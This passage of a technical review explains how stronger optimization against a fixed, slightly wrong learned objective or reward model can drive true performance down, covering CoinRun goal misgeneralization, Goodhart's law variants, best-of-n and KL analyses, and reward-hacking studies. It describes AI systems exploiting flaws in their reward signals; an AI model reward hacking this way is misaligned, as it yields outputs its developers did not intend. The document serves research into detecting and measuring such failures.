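# Experiments that vary optimization pressure while holding a learned objective fixed

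## What is held fixed, what is varied, and why

Developers train a machine-learning system by scoring its outputs and adjusting its internal parameters so that later outputs score better. This process doesn't guarantee that the trained system pursues exactly what the developers intended. Its *learned objective*, meaning whatever it has come to score or pursue, may match the intended objective almost everywhere but differ in a few places. AI safety researchers have long worried that such an error stays small only under weak optimization. If something searches hard enough for outputs that do well on the slightly wrong objective, the results may be far from what anyone intended.

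In these experiments, researchers freeze the learned objective, raise only the strength of the search (the *optimization pressure*), and score the results with an independent measure of what the developers intended. Most of the better-known evidence about misdirected AI systems comes from experiments that used other designs.

### How a learned objective goes slightly wrong

Much of the vocabulary comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* considers trained models that themselves search over possible actions or plans, and distinguishes the objective used to select a model in training from the objective the model uses in its own search. Training scores only a model's outputs, so two models with different objectives get the same score if they behave alike on the training data, and the score gives no basis for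 choosing the one with the right objective. The paper calls a model *pseudo-aligned* when its objective agrees with the training objective on past training data but not reliably on data it may encounter later.

The usual example is an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then moved the coin to random reachable spots. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, "reach the coin" and "go right" always earned the same reward, and the agent learned something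 closer to "go right". Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

The wrong objective is harder to locate within the agent. The agent had learned both a critic, which estimates future reward, and an actor, which chooses the moves. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was in view. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there, leaving behind the position that the critic rated highest. So the two parts had learned different wrong objectives, which is one reason freezing an agent's internal goal is harder than it sounds.

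An earlier write-up of the same project, by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, adds a warning about inspection. On ordinary levels, interpretability tools credited the coin with raising the critic's estimate. On levels with a moved coin they generally did not. (Jacob Hilton pointed out in a comment that the modified levels came from a different version of the game, so the coin's position was not the only thing that had changed.)

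Langosco and colleagues state that their result does not demonstrate a search running inside the agent. It doesn't have to in order to count as goal misgeneralization, which Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define by behaviour alone: the system remains capable of the intended task in the new setting, but its behaviour there fits some other goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also found policies in similar maze games that stayed capable enough to pursue the wrong goal on levels where it differed from the right one.

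The researchers exposed the CoinRun error by moving the coin, not by making the agent search harder for "rightness". The failure would have appeared with any amount of effort sufficient to cross the level. CoinRun is therefore good evidence that learned objectives can be wrong without anyone noticing in training, but it provides no evidence about how stronger optimization affects the error.

The CoinRun error is also large in one sense, because "go right" and "reach the coin" are quite different goals that happened to coincide. Hubinger and colleagues describe a second possibility, *approximate alignment*, in which the learned objective is nearly the same function as the training objective but differs because the network cannot represent the training objective perfectly. Claims that small errors grow large apply most directly to that case.

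### The amplification hypothesis

Search selects outputs with high scores. An output can score highly because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. As selection gets stricter, a growing share of the selected outputs may be there because the scorer overrates them. The *amplification hypothesis* is that optimization pressure turns a small error in the learned objective into a large divergence from the intended one in this way.

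Suppose that one answer in a thousand contains a trick that the scorer badly overrates. A single sample will almost never contain the trick, and the scorer's average error is tiny. If we instead draw a thousand answers and keep the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one contains the trick is about 63%. When one does, and the overrating is large enough to beat every answer without it, the search returns the trick, even though the scorer is exactly as accurate as before. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes amplification as an error that is rare under the original model and becomes common under selection, and notes that this can happen without the optimizer representing the scorer's weakness.

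The idea is widespread. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, refer to a "misspecification-amplifying effect". A recent survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, lists "optimization amplification" among the forces behind reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward signal. It describes how strong search drives models into regions where the signal extrapolates poorly, and even calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of optimizing a compressed version of human goals.

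A scorer can be wrong about every output without selection on its scores doing any harm. Wahi gives the example of a scorer that adds the same constant to every output's true score, and so still ranks the outputs perfectly. The harm depends on whether the errors fall on outputs that the search favours, and on how large the rare errors are. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the outcome of heavy optimization depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. Depending on that tail, over-optimizing may be useless for the true goal or harmful to it. An average error measured on ordinary outputs therefore cannot show which will happen, since two scorers with the same average error can have very different tails.

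Both results belong to the literature on *Goodhart's law*. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the idea from Goodhart through Keith Hoskin, who reformulated it, to Marilyn Strathern, who popularized it. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

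*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a measure can fail to serve the intended goal. In the *regressional* form, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise, so the winners turn out worse than their scores suggest. In the *extremal* form, selection reaches unusual cases where the ordinary relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. In the *causal* form, someone intervenes on the measure, or on whatever produces it, and the intervention breaks the link to the goal. In the *adversarial* form, another agent with its own goals exploits the fact that the measure guides decisions.

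Manheim and Garrabrant write that the importance of these effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the measure. This is the most general form of the amplification hypothesis, and they offer it as an observation, without measurements. The four mechanisms differ in their predicted effects. Regressional effects are unavoidable with any inexact measure, but under simple assumptions about the noise they only slow progress on the true goal. If amplification means that harder search makes things worse, the evidence has to show a decline on the true goal, not just slower progress.

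### Why longer training does not test it

Training a system for longer changes several things at once, so if the system drifts from what its developers intended, it is hard to tell which change caused the drift.

Further training can change a learned objective. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, most of them in two stages with a different target in each, and then tested which objects the agents chose from unfamiliar pairs. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked. When the two targets shared a feature, the preference for it grew stronger and held back the learning of new features, and reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Because these agents switched tasks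 between stages, the study does not measure how much an objective changes under more of the same training. Still, a researcher who compares an early checkpoint with a late one cannot assume that both have the same objective.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a trained system does not fully satisfy its learning objective, and that this objective is itself at best a proxy for the true goal. A longer run may improve the system's fit to the learning objective while making that objective's flaws more harmful, and a single curve of performance over time combines the two effects.

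Some experiments that vary optimization pressure also vary the agent's skill. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave agents a deliberately flawed reward and varied model size, number of training steps, precision of action and quality of observation, treating each as a stand-in for optimization power. As models grew, the flawed reward went up and the true reward went down, in some cases abruptly. The flawed reward function stayed the same, which makes this much better evidence than an ordinary training run. But a larger model or one with sharper sensors can do things that a weaker one cannot, so the decline might come from new abilities rather than from harder selection among the same options. For example, finer control left the flawed reward roughly constant while the true reward fell, which is hard to explain as the agent getting more of the flawed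 reward.

Hubinger and colleagues anticipated a version of this problem. They describe a system with a wrong objective that behaves well only because it has not yet found the complicated strategy that would serve that objective better. Once it can find that strategy, its behaviour changes sharply, even though its objective was just as wrong before.

### The parts of the experiment

An experiment needs five parts to separate these influences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard example. It uses language models and *reward models*, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

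| Part | What it does | In the experiment by Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | Produces outputs before any selection | A GPT-3 language model fine-tuned on human demonstrations, usually with 1.2 billion parameters |
| Frozen evaluator | Scores outputs, with parameters that never change | Reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters |
| Search procedure | Uses the scores to favour some outputs over others | Best-of-n or reinforcement learning |
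| Pressure setting | Controls how strongly the search favours high scores | Number of samples or training steps |
| Trusted reference | Scores the selected outputs and plays no part in selecting them | A separate "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters |

Within one comparison, only the pressure setting changes. In *best-of-n*, the researcher draws n answers from the base policy and keeps the one that the frozen evaluator scores highest, so raising n adds pressure without altering any network. Reinforcement learning updates the language model step by step, but the evaluator is still frozen. The inputs must also stay the same, and Wahi points out that an agent's environment and available actions must too. Giving an agent access to new files halfway through the experiment would change more than the pressure.

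Wahi also separates adaptation to a fixed evaluator from *co-adaptation*, in which developers repair the evaluator after each round of exploitation and then optimize against the repaired version. Co-adaptation is closer to how companies work, but it changes the objective between measurements.

A reward model is an explicit learned objective, so experimenters can freeze it. It can also contain the kind of error at issue. Hubinger and colleagues note that even when engineers write the search procedure and only the model of the training objective is learned, the training data don't determine that model outside the training distribution. Whether results from such systems carry over to a goal embedded in an agent is a separate question.

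The trusted reference is the hardest part to get, because human judgements are expensive and measuring small effects at many levels of pressure takes a great many of them. Gao and colleagues used the gold model in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained the smaller reward models on those labels, holding back a tenth for validation. Each evaluator was an imperfect copy of a reference that could score any answer cheaply. But the gold model is not human intent, so the experiment does not capture the error that arises if people's labels fail to reflect what they want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

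At each pressure setting, researchers compute two averages over the selected outputs. The *proxy score* comes from the frozen evaluator, and the *reference score* comes from the trusted reference. The reference must not influence which outputs are selected. A researcher who stops the search when the reference score peaks is also optimizing the reference, so the result no longer describes the frozen evaluator alone.

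Not every form of Goodhart's law can appear in such a setup. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see the adversarial form because they judged their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned that their trends might not hold once models could. That judgement applied to GPT-3-class models in 2022 and would need to be checked again for stronger ones.

### Measuring how far the outputs have moved

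A count of samples and a count of training steps are different units. Researchers often convert them to a common quantity, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* or KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized distribution of outputs has moved from the base policy. For a base policy $\pi_0$ and an optimized policy $\pi$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

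where the sum runs over all possible outputs $y$. With the natural logarithm the unit is the *nat*.

Suppose a base policy produces only two kinds of answer, padded ones 10% of the time and concise ones 90% of the time, and search against an evaluator that overrates padding raises the padded share to 50%. The KL divergence from the base policy is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats. It rises to about 1.76 nats when 90% of answers are padded and to ln 10, about 2.30, when all of them are. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It also depends on direction, so starting from an even split and moving to 10% padded gives about 0.37 nats, not 0.51.

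The formula does not include scores, so if the two kinds of answer differed only in a detail that affected neither the evaluator's score nor the reference score, the same shift from 10% to 50% would still come to 0.51 nats. Gao and colleagues make the same point in general terms, and add that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. They found that KL gave clean trends within any one optimization method, but they advise against using it to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

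## What would count as amplification

The simplest test for amplification, whether the proxy score minus the reference score grows as optimization pressure rises, is a poor one on its own. Both scores are averages over the same selected outputs, and the difference between them grows for almost any imperfect evaluator, including evaluators that are safe to optimize arbitrarily hard.

### The signed gap

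For a policy $\pi$, meaning whatever distribution of outputs the search produces, Wahi defines the *signed gap* as

$$g(\pi) = \hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi),$$

where $\hat{J}$ is the proxy score and $J$ is the reference score. A positive gap means that the evaluator overrates the selected outputs on average. (Some researchers subtract the other way round. Wang and colleagues define their "proxy gap" as true reward minus proxy reward, so for them overrated outputs have a negative gap.)

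The two scores have to be on a common scale, or the gap mostly measures a difference in units. Even then, a harmless constant error shifts the gap at every level of pressure. Wahi therefore suggests also reporting the gap minus its value at the base policy, $g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)$, which removes the constant error. Gao and colleagues removed it by shifting each reward model so that the base policy's average score was zero.

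Subtracting the gap at the base policy can matter a lot. In Wahi's example, the base policy produces one of five outputs, with an average true reward of 0.31. One evaluator gives its top score to a bad output that appears once in 200 draws. Another gives its top score to a worthless output that appears in half of all draws. As n grows, best-of-n against either evaluator returns the overrated output almost every time, and the gap approaches 0.9. But on Wahi's figures the gap at the base policy is about −0.01 for the evaluator with the rare error and 0.44 for the one with the common error, so search produced nearly all of the final gap in the first case and only about half in the second.

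There is also a limit to how fast the gap can grow. If the evaluator's error on any single output always lies within a range of width $M$, then

$$|g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)| \le M\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}{2}}.$$

In the earlier example of padded answers, raising the padded share from 10% to 50% moved the policy by 0.51 nats. Suppose the evaluator overrates padded answers by 1 point and scores concise ones correctly. The gap between the evaluator's score and the reference score then grows by 0.4, from 0.1 to 0.5, and the bound allows an increase of just over 0.5. The bound does not show whether the reference score rose or fell, and Wahi recommends reporting both scores alongside any gap.

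### Why a growing gap is too weak

Suppose the true quality of the base policy's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The evaluator's score is the true quality plus independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance 0.25, so the scores have variance 1.25. This evaluator is slightly imprecise, but it doesn't systematically overrate or underrate any kind of answer.

Best-of-n selects the highest of n proxy scores. When the scores are normal with mean zero, the expected value of the highest is their standard deviation times a constant that depends only on n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) includes this standard result in its analysis of best-of-n. The constant is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so with a standard deviation of 1.118, the expected proxy scores are about 1.72, 2.80 and 3.62.

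To find how much of the winning score is real, we need a regression formula. If true quality $X$ and noise $Z$ are independent and normal, and the score is $\hat{X} = X + Z$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \left(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\right)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

Here the fraction is 1/1.25, or 0.8. On average, four fifths of the winning score is true quality and one fifth is lucky noise.

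| Draws | Proxy score | True quality | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |

The gap more than doubles between 10 draws and 1,000, but true quality does too, so someone using this evaluator would be right to search harder. Because the gap is always a fifth of the proxy score, it grows whenever the search raises that score.

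This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues describe with the formula. The formula also holds approximately when the noise is small and bounded instead of normal. They point out that if regressional Goodhart were the only thing wrong with an evaluator, the reference score would always rise with the proxy score. So when researchers see the reference score fall, they know the evaluator has another flaw.

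The noise does have to be independent of quality. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even normally distributed noise can make best-of-n worse than a random draw if the noise is largest on the worst outputs. With enough draws, the highest scores then go to bad answers that the evaluator happened to overrate by a wide margin.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* calls the harmless case *benign* Goodhart. The proxy becomes less and less informative about the goal as selection gets stricter, but the goal still reaches its maximum. In the calculation above, for example, small differences in score give almost no information about quality among answers with extremely high scores, but the answers keep getting better as the threshold rises.

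### A reference score that falls

Suppose the same evaluator has a defect that gives one output in a thousand a proxy score of 6 when its true quality is −2. The rest are as before. A score of 6 beats nearly every ordinary output, so the search almost always selects a defective output if it draws one. As with the rare trick described earlier, the chance of drawing at least one is about 1% in 10 draws, 10% in 100 and 63% in 1,000. At 1,000 draws, the average true quality is 0.37 × 2.90 + 0.63 × (−2), or about −0.20.

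| Draws | Proxy score | True quality | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.76 | 1.34 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 3.11 | 1.84 | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.13 | −0.20 | 5.32 |

These calculations use invented numbers for illustration. The pattern differs from the one noise produced. True quality peaks at about 1.85 with roughly 80 draws and then declines, while the proxy score keeps climbing. The pressure at which true quality peaks is the *turning point*. By 1,000 draws, the user would have done better to take the first answer.

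The defect hardly shows up on ordinary outputs. It raises the evaluator's average error on the base policy from zero to 0.008, and the variance of the error from 0.25 to about 0.31. Independent normal noise with that larger variance would still leave true quality at about 2.83 after 1,000 draws, which is why an experiment would include a noise-matched arm.

A more demanding standard of evidence requires the reference score to fall while the proxy score rises. Wahi treats this pattern as an operational signal of overoptimization. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking by the same pattern, with the added condition that the selected outputs keep moving away from the base policy.

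This standard misses some kinds of failure. Wahi notes that an exploit may already be common in the base policy, or may raise the proxy score without changing task quality. An evaluator that merely stops being useful under optimization pressure fits the amplification hypothesis less well than one that becomes harmful.

### Four possible curves

Khalaf and colleagues proved a theorem about the possible shapes of the reference score's curve. Despite its heading, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", the theorem does not show that the reference score must eventually fall when the evaluator is imperfect.

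They begin by replacing each output's proxy score with its rank $u$ among the base policy's outputs, from 0 for the lowest-scoring to 1 for the highest-scoring. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. With best-of-n, the rank of the winner has density $nu^{n-1}$, which piles up near 1 as n grows. If $r(u)$ is the average true reward of outputs at rank $u$, the reference score is

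$$J_n = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

The theorem has three conditions.

1. More pressure has to favour higher scores consistently. For any two ranks, raising the pressure must increase the probability of the higher one relative to the lower one.
2. The proportional rate at which pressure changes an output's probability must increase with its rank.
3. The true reward must be bounded. (The proof also needs it to be non-negative, which adding a constant can ensure.)

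Best-of-n meets the conditions on pressure. Increasing the number of draws from $n_1$ to $n_2$ multiplies the density at rank $u$ by $(n_2/n_1)u^{n_2-n_1}$, which increases with $u$. By the theorem, the reference score therefore rises throughout, falls throughout, rises then falls, or falls then rises. Which of these happens depends on how true reward changes with proxy score at the two ends of the ranking.

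| Curve | True reward among the lowest-scoring outputs | True reward among the highest-scoring outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | Rises with proxy score | Rises with proxy score |
| Rise, then fall | Rises with proxy score | Falls with proxy score |
| Fall, then rise | Falls with proxy score | Rises with proxy score |
| Immediate decline | Falls with proxy score | Falls with proxy score |

As optimization pressure increases, true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, or fall from the start. Only the second is the usual picture of overoptimization. True reward rises steadily if outputs get better on average all the way up the evaluator's ranking. An evaluator can meet this condition even if it is wrong about nearly every individual output, as the purely noisy evaluator does. In Wahi's five-output example, best-of-n against the evaluator with the rare error raises true reward from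 0.31 to a peak of about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10. Against the evaluator with the common error, true reward falls from the start.

Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem too broadly, because a bounded true reward can produce a curve with more than one turn. Suppose the true reward is 0 for answers in the bottom half of the evaluator's ranking and 1 for answers from there to the 99th percentile. Above the 99th percentile it is 0 again, except for the top one in 100,000 answers, where it is 1. The average true reward is then 0.49 for a single draw, rises to about 0.93 for best-of-6, falls to about 0.01 for best-of-1,000 and rises again to almost 1 for best-of-1,000,000.

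Gui and colleagues proved a version that avoids this problem, in which the best-of-n curve can change direction fewer times than $r(u)$ but never more. The four shapes are a complete list only if true reward changes direction at most once as proxy rank increases.

Their result also implies that if the reference score really declines as n rises, higher-scoring outputs must be worse on average over some part of the ranking. Independent normal noise never produces this pattern, but the defective evaluator does in the top 0.1%.

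The position of that stretch determines how many draws are needed to see the effect. Gui and colleagues show that if two evaluators' curves $r(u)$ differ only in the top share $\delta$ of the ranking, their reference scores at n draws differ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$ times the full range of true reward. If $\delta$ is one in a thousand, that limit is 1% of the range for 10 draws and 63% for 1,000. A researcher who stops at 10 draws would almost certainly miss the defect, and a curve that has risen up to that point may still fall at larger n.

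Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach the same four shapes by a different argument. They consider problems where every answer is either right or wrong, so best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. A second draw helps only if a random right answer usually outscores a random wrong one. With very many draws, the result depends on which group has more extreme high scores.

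If both groups have normally distributed scores, accuracy rises and then falls when right answers have the higher mean, $\mu_c > \mu_w$, but wrong answers have the larger spread, $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

$$n^{\star} = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

draws. This is a rough scale for the turnover, and accuracy need not peak exactly there. It is very sensitive to the spreads. If the means differ by 1 and the spreads by 0.4, $n^{\star}$ is about 23. If the spreads differ by 0.2, it is about 270,000. Two evaluators with the same kind of flaw could therefore look completely different in an experiment that stops at 1,000 draws.

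None of this settles how often a fall occurs, which is an empirical question. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that a harmful fall is plausibly the default under strong optimization, because the better outcomes require narrow conditions that a real discrepancy is unlikely to satisfy. It adds that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The best-of-n results support this second claim, at least for a researcher who has no reference scores from the top of the ranking.

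### A fall that tracks the evaluator's error

In a convincing *amplification signature*, the reference score falls systematically, the fall depends on the size of the evaluator's error, and it disappears when the same search optimizes the reference itself. Without this evidence, even a clear fall could be due to noisy measurement, or to heavy search damaging outputs for a reason unrelated to the evaluator's error.

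A systematic downturn is hard to establish because any noisy curve has a highest point and appears to fall after it, unless that point is the last one. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, five of six curves for one kind of noise were inconclusive, with apparent peaks that were only sampling fluctuations, even though each curve was based on 20,000 simulated sets of answers. Gui and colleagues had proved that no true peak can exist for this kind of noise. They therefore count a downturn only if a 95% confidence interval for the drop, widened to account for selecting the peak, lies entirely above zero.

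Varying the size of the error gives a stronger check. If the evaluator's defect affected one output in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, best-of-1,000 sampling would give an average true quality of about 2.43 instead of −0.20. If repairing part of an evaluator's error doesn't change the fall in true quality, the fall probably has another cause.

For the last check, an experiment needs a *reference arm*, a comparison run in which the search selects on the trusted reference. In the worked example, this run would give true quality of about 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24 for 10, 100 and 1,000 draws. The defect would not change these figures, because an output with a true quality of −2 would almost never be selected. If the reference score fell in this run too, the evaluator's error could not explain the drop.

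### Drops in small simulated worlds

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tested thousands of combinations of world, reward and error. In each world, an agent moves between a finite number of states, choosing an action in each one and collecting reward. The worlds were square grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, grids with a cliff that the agent might slip over, randomly generated worlds with up to 512 states, and branching trees. All were simple enough for a computer to find the best policy directly. For each reward function and level of pressure, the researchers computed the agent's policy with value iteration, a standard algorithm that works out how much future reward each choice leads to.

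They defined pressure as $\lambda = e^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of *regularization*, a constraint that keeps a policy from pursuing reward single-mindedly. Pressure runs from 0 to 1 and falls as regularization gets stronger. They applied regularization in two ways.

- With *maximal causal entropy*, the agent receives a bonus of $\alpha$ times the randomness of its choices.
- With *Boltzmann rationality*, the agent picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the most reward it can expect after taking that action.

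For example, suppose one of two actions leads to 1 unit more reward than the other. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks the better one 73% of the time when $\alpha$ is 1 (a pressure of 0.37) and more than 99.99% of the time when $\alpha$ is 0.1 (a pressure of 0.90). The values of $Q$ are the same at both levels, and only how strictly the agent acts on them changes, so this is an unusually clean way to add pressure without adding skill. The two methods gave similar results.

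To control the size of the error, the researchers drew two reward functions at random, called one of them the true reward $R_0$, and blended it with the other:

$$R_t = (1-t)R_0 + tR_1.$$

At $t = 0$ the proxy is the true reward, and at $t = 1$ it is an independent draw. Each run used ten proxies along this line. The researchers measured each proxy's error as the angle between it and the true reward, after removing differences that cannot affect which policies score better. The angle is zero exactly when the proxy and the true reward rank all policies in the same order.

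They then rescaled every reward so that the worst possible policy scored 0 and the best scored 1. The *normalized drop height* is the peak true reward minus the true reward at maximum optimization pressure. (The printed formula reverses this subtraction, which would make every drop negative, but the reported results treat drops as positive.) They compared this measure with four other, more complicated measures of the same effect and found that all five were highly correlated.

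A drop occurred in 19.3% of the experiment's 30,400 data points. Optimizing an imperfect proxy all the way was therefore usually no worse than stopping early, but exceptions were not rare. Drop heights followed a roughly exponential distribution, so small drops were much more common than large ones.

In a separate set of randomly generated worlds, drops tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward. The correlation was 0.29, so this distance accounted for only about 8% of the variation in drop height. Closer proxies also tended to reach their peak at higher pressure. The number of states made no significant difference, and drops were smaller for agents that gave little weight to future reward.

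The design includes a reference arm in which the proxy is the true reward. There, more pressure raises the true reward, so no drop can occur. Together with the fixed rewards and the dependence on error, this comparison makes the study some of the cleanest evidence that pressure alone can turn a wrong objective from helpful to harmful.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drops geometrically. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. These frequencies are the policy's coordinates, so every policy is a point, and the set of all possible policies is a solid with flat faces. Any reward function is a direction in that space, and a policy scores better the further it lies in that direction.

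Suppose we start inside the solid and always move in the direction that increases the proxy fastest. At first this is the proxy's own direction, and if the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees away from it, the true reward increases too. Eventually we hit a face and can't go straight on. We can still increase the proxy by sliding along the face, but this new direction may decrease the true reward.

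In a two-dimensional example, suppose the proxy points straight up, the true reward points 40 degrees to the left of up, and the ceiling slopes upward to the right at 20 degrees. After hitting the ceiling, we slide along it, up and to the right. Each unit of movement adds 0.34 to the proxy and subtracts 0.34 from the true reward. If the true reward pointed only 10 degrees to the left, each unit would add 0.17 to it instead. In this setup, true reward can fall only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the ceiling.

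This explains why smaller errors cause fewer drops and why drops become more likely at higher pressure. The researchers prove that each new stretch of the path gains proxy reward no faster than the one before, so the faces we slide along become closer to perpendicular to the proxy's direction, and a smaller error is enough to make true reward fall. The direction of the error matters as well as its size. If the true reward in the example had leaned 40 degrees to the right instead of the left, sliding along the same ceiling would have increased it.

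The explanation also led to a stopping rule. Given an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards, the rule halts the search before any true reward within that limit could start to fall. It prevented every drop in the experiment, which is good evidence that the geometry is right. But it often halted searches that would have kept improving, and so lost on average between 10% and 44% of true reward, depending on the type of world.

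The 19.3% figure depends on the mix of worlds and error sizes that the researchers chose, and some of their proxies were very inaccurate, so it is not an estimate of how often a trained reward model would fail. It is evidence against the idea that strong optimization of any imperfect objective leads to a fall by default, at least in worlds like these. It is less clear whether this result applies to learned objectives, because the errors here came from blending in a random reward, and there is little reason to think that a trained evaluator's mistakes are distributed the same way.

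## Sample counts: best-of-n against a frozen reward model

Karwowski and colleagues chose the errors in their proxies, but a trained reward model's errors arise from training. Best-of-n is the simplest way to see how selection interacts with those errors.

Best-of-n only picks among draws from the base policy, so even best-of-1,000 returns an answer that the policy could have written on a single draw. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, which may then write things it would almost never have written before. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives reliable performance and simple mathematics as two more reasons to use best-of-n in studies like these.

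The reference arm, in which the trusted reference selects the answer, also takes almost no extra work. The best of eleven draws, as scored by the reference, is never worse than the best of the first ten, so drawing more samples cannot lower the reference score in this arm. If the reference score falls when the frozen evaluator selects instead, and the fall is too large to be sampling error, the cause must be how the evaluator ranks the answers.

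One prompt is not enough to see this. Gao and colleagues print the answers that their search chose, using a 12-million-parameter proxy, for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Draws | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
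| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-n selects the right answer to the riddle within the first ten samples, but replaces it as more are drawn. The gold score fluctuates and ends at its highest value, for the wrong answer "pothole", so the gold model also gets the riddle wrong. A clear trend appears only in averages over many prompts.

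### From draws to nats

The KL divergence of best-of-n follows from the ranks introduced earlier, where the rank $u$ of a single draw has density 1 and that of the winner of n draws has density $nu^{n-1}$. It is the average, over winners, of the logarithm of the ratio between these densities:

$$\mathrm{KL}_n = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln u\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

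The last step works because the average of $\ln u$ over winners is $-1/n$.

For n = 10, the formula gives 2.303 − 0.900, or about 1.40 nats. For n = 1,000, it gives 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.91 nats. A hundred times as many draws moves the policy only about four times as far. Beyond that, each tenfold increase in draws adds about 2.3 nats, so reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion draws per prompt. The main weakness of best-of-n is that it can't apply very strong pressure with a practical number of draws and will miss any exploit that the generator almost never produces.

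The derivation treats ranks as continuous, which in effect assumes that the generator never writes the same answer twice. Many papers nevertheless treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. In their simplest counterexample, a generator gives one of two answers with equal probability. Ten draws almost always include the better one, so the true divergence is about 0.69 nats, or ln 2, which is the maximum possible. The formula gives 1.40 nats at ten draws and keeps growing with more draws.

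The formula is accurate when the draws are unlikely to include the same answer twice. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For 1,000 draws from a generator whose answers each have a probability below one in a billion, the error is at most about 0.002 nats. Long answers are usually improbable enough for the formula to be accurate, but short factual ones may not be. For prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula gave too high a value even at about 20 draws.

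The formula can also mislead when there are rare answers with very high scores, which matter most for amplification. In another of their examples, the generator has five possible answers. The highest-scoring one appears once in 10,000 draws, and the other four are equally common. At 100 draws the true divergence is about 1.4 nats, but the formula gives 3.6. The true value stays low until there are enough draws to start finding the rare answer, then climbs towards 9.2 nats. A plot against the formula would hide this jump. The number of draws, n, is always exact, so it is safer to report it alongside any figure in nats.

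### A whole curve from one pool of answers

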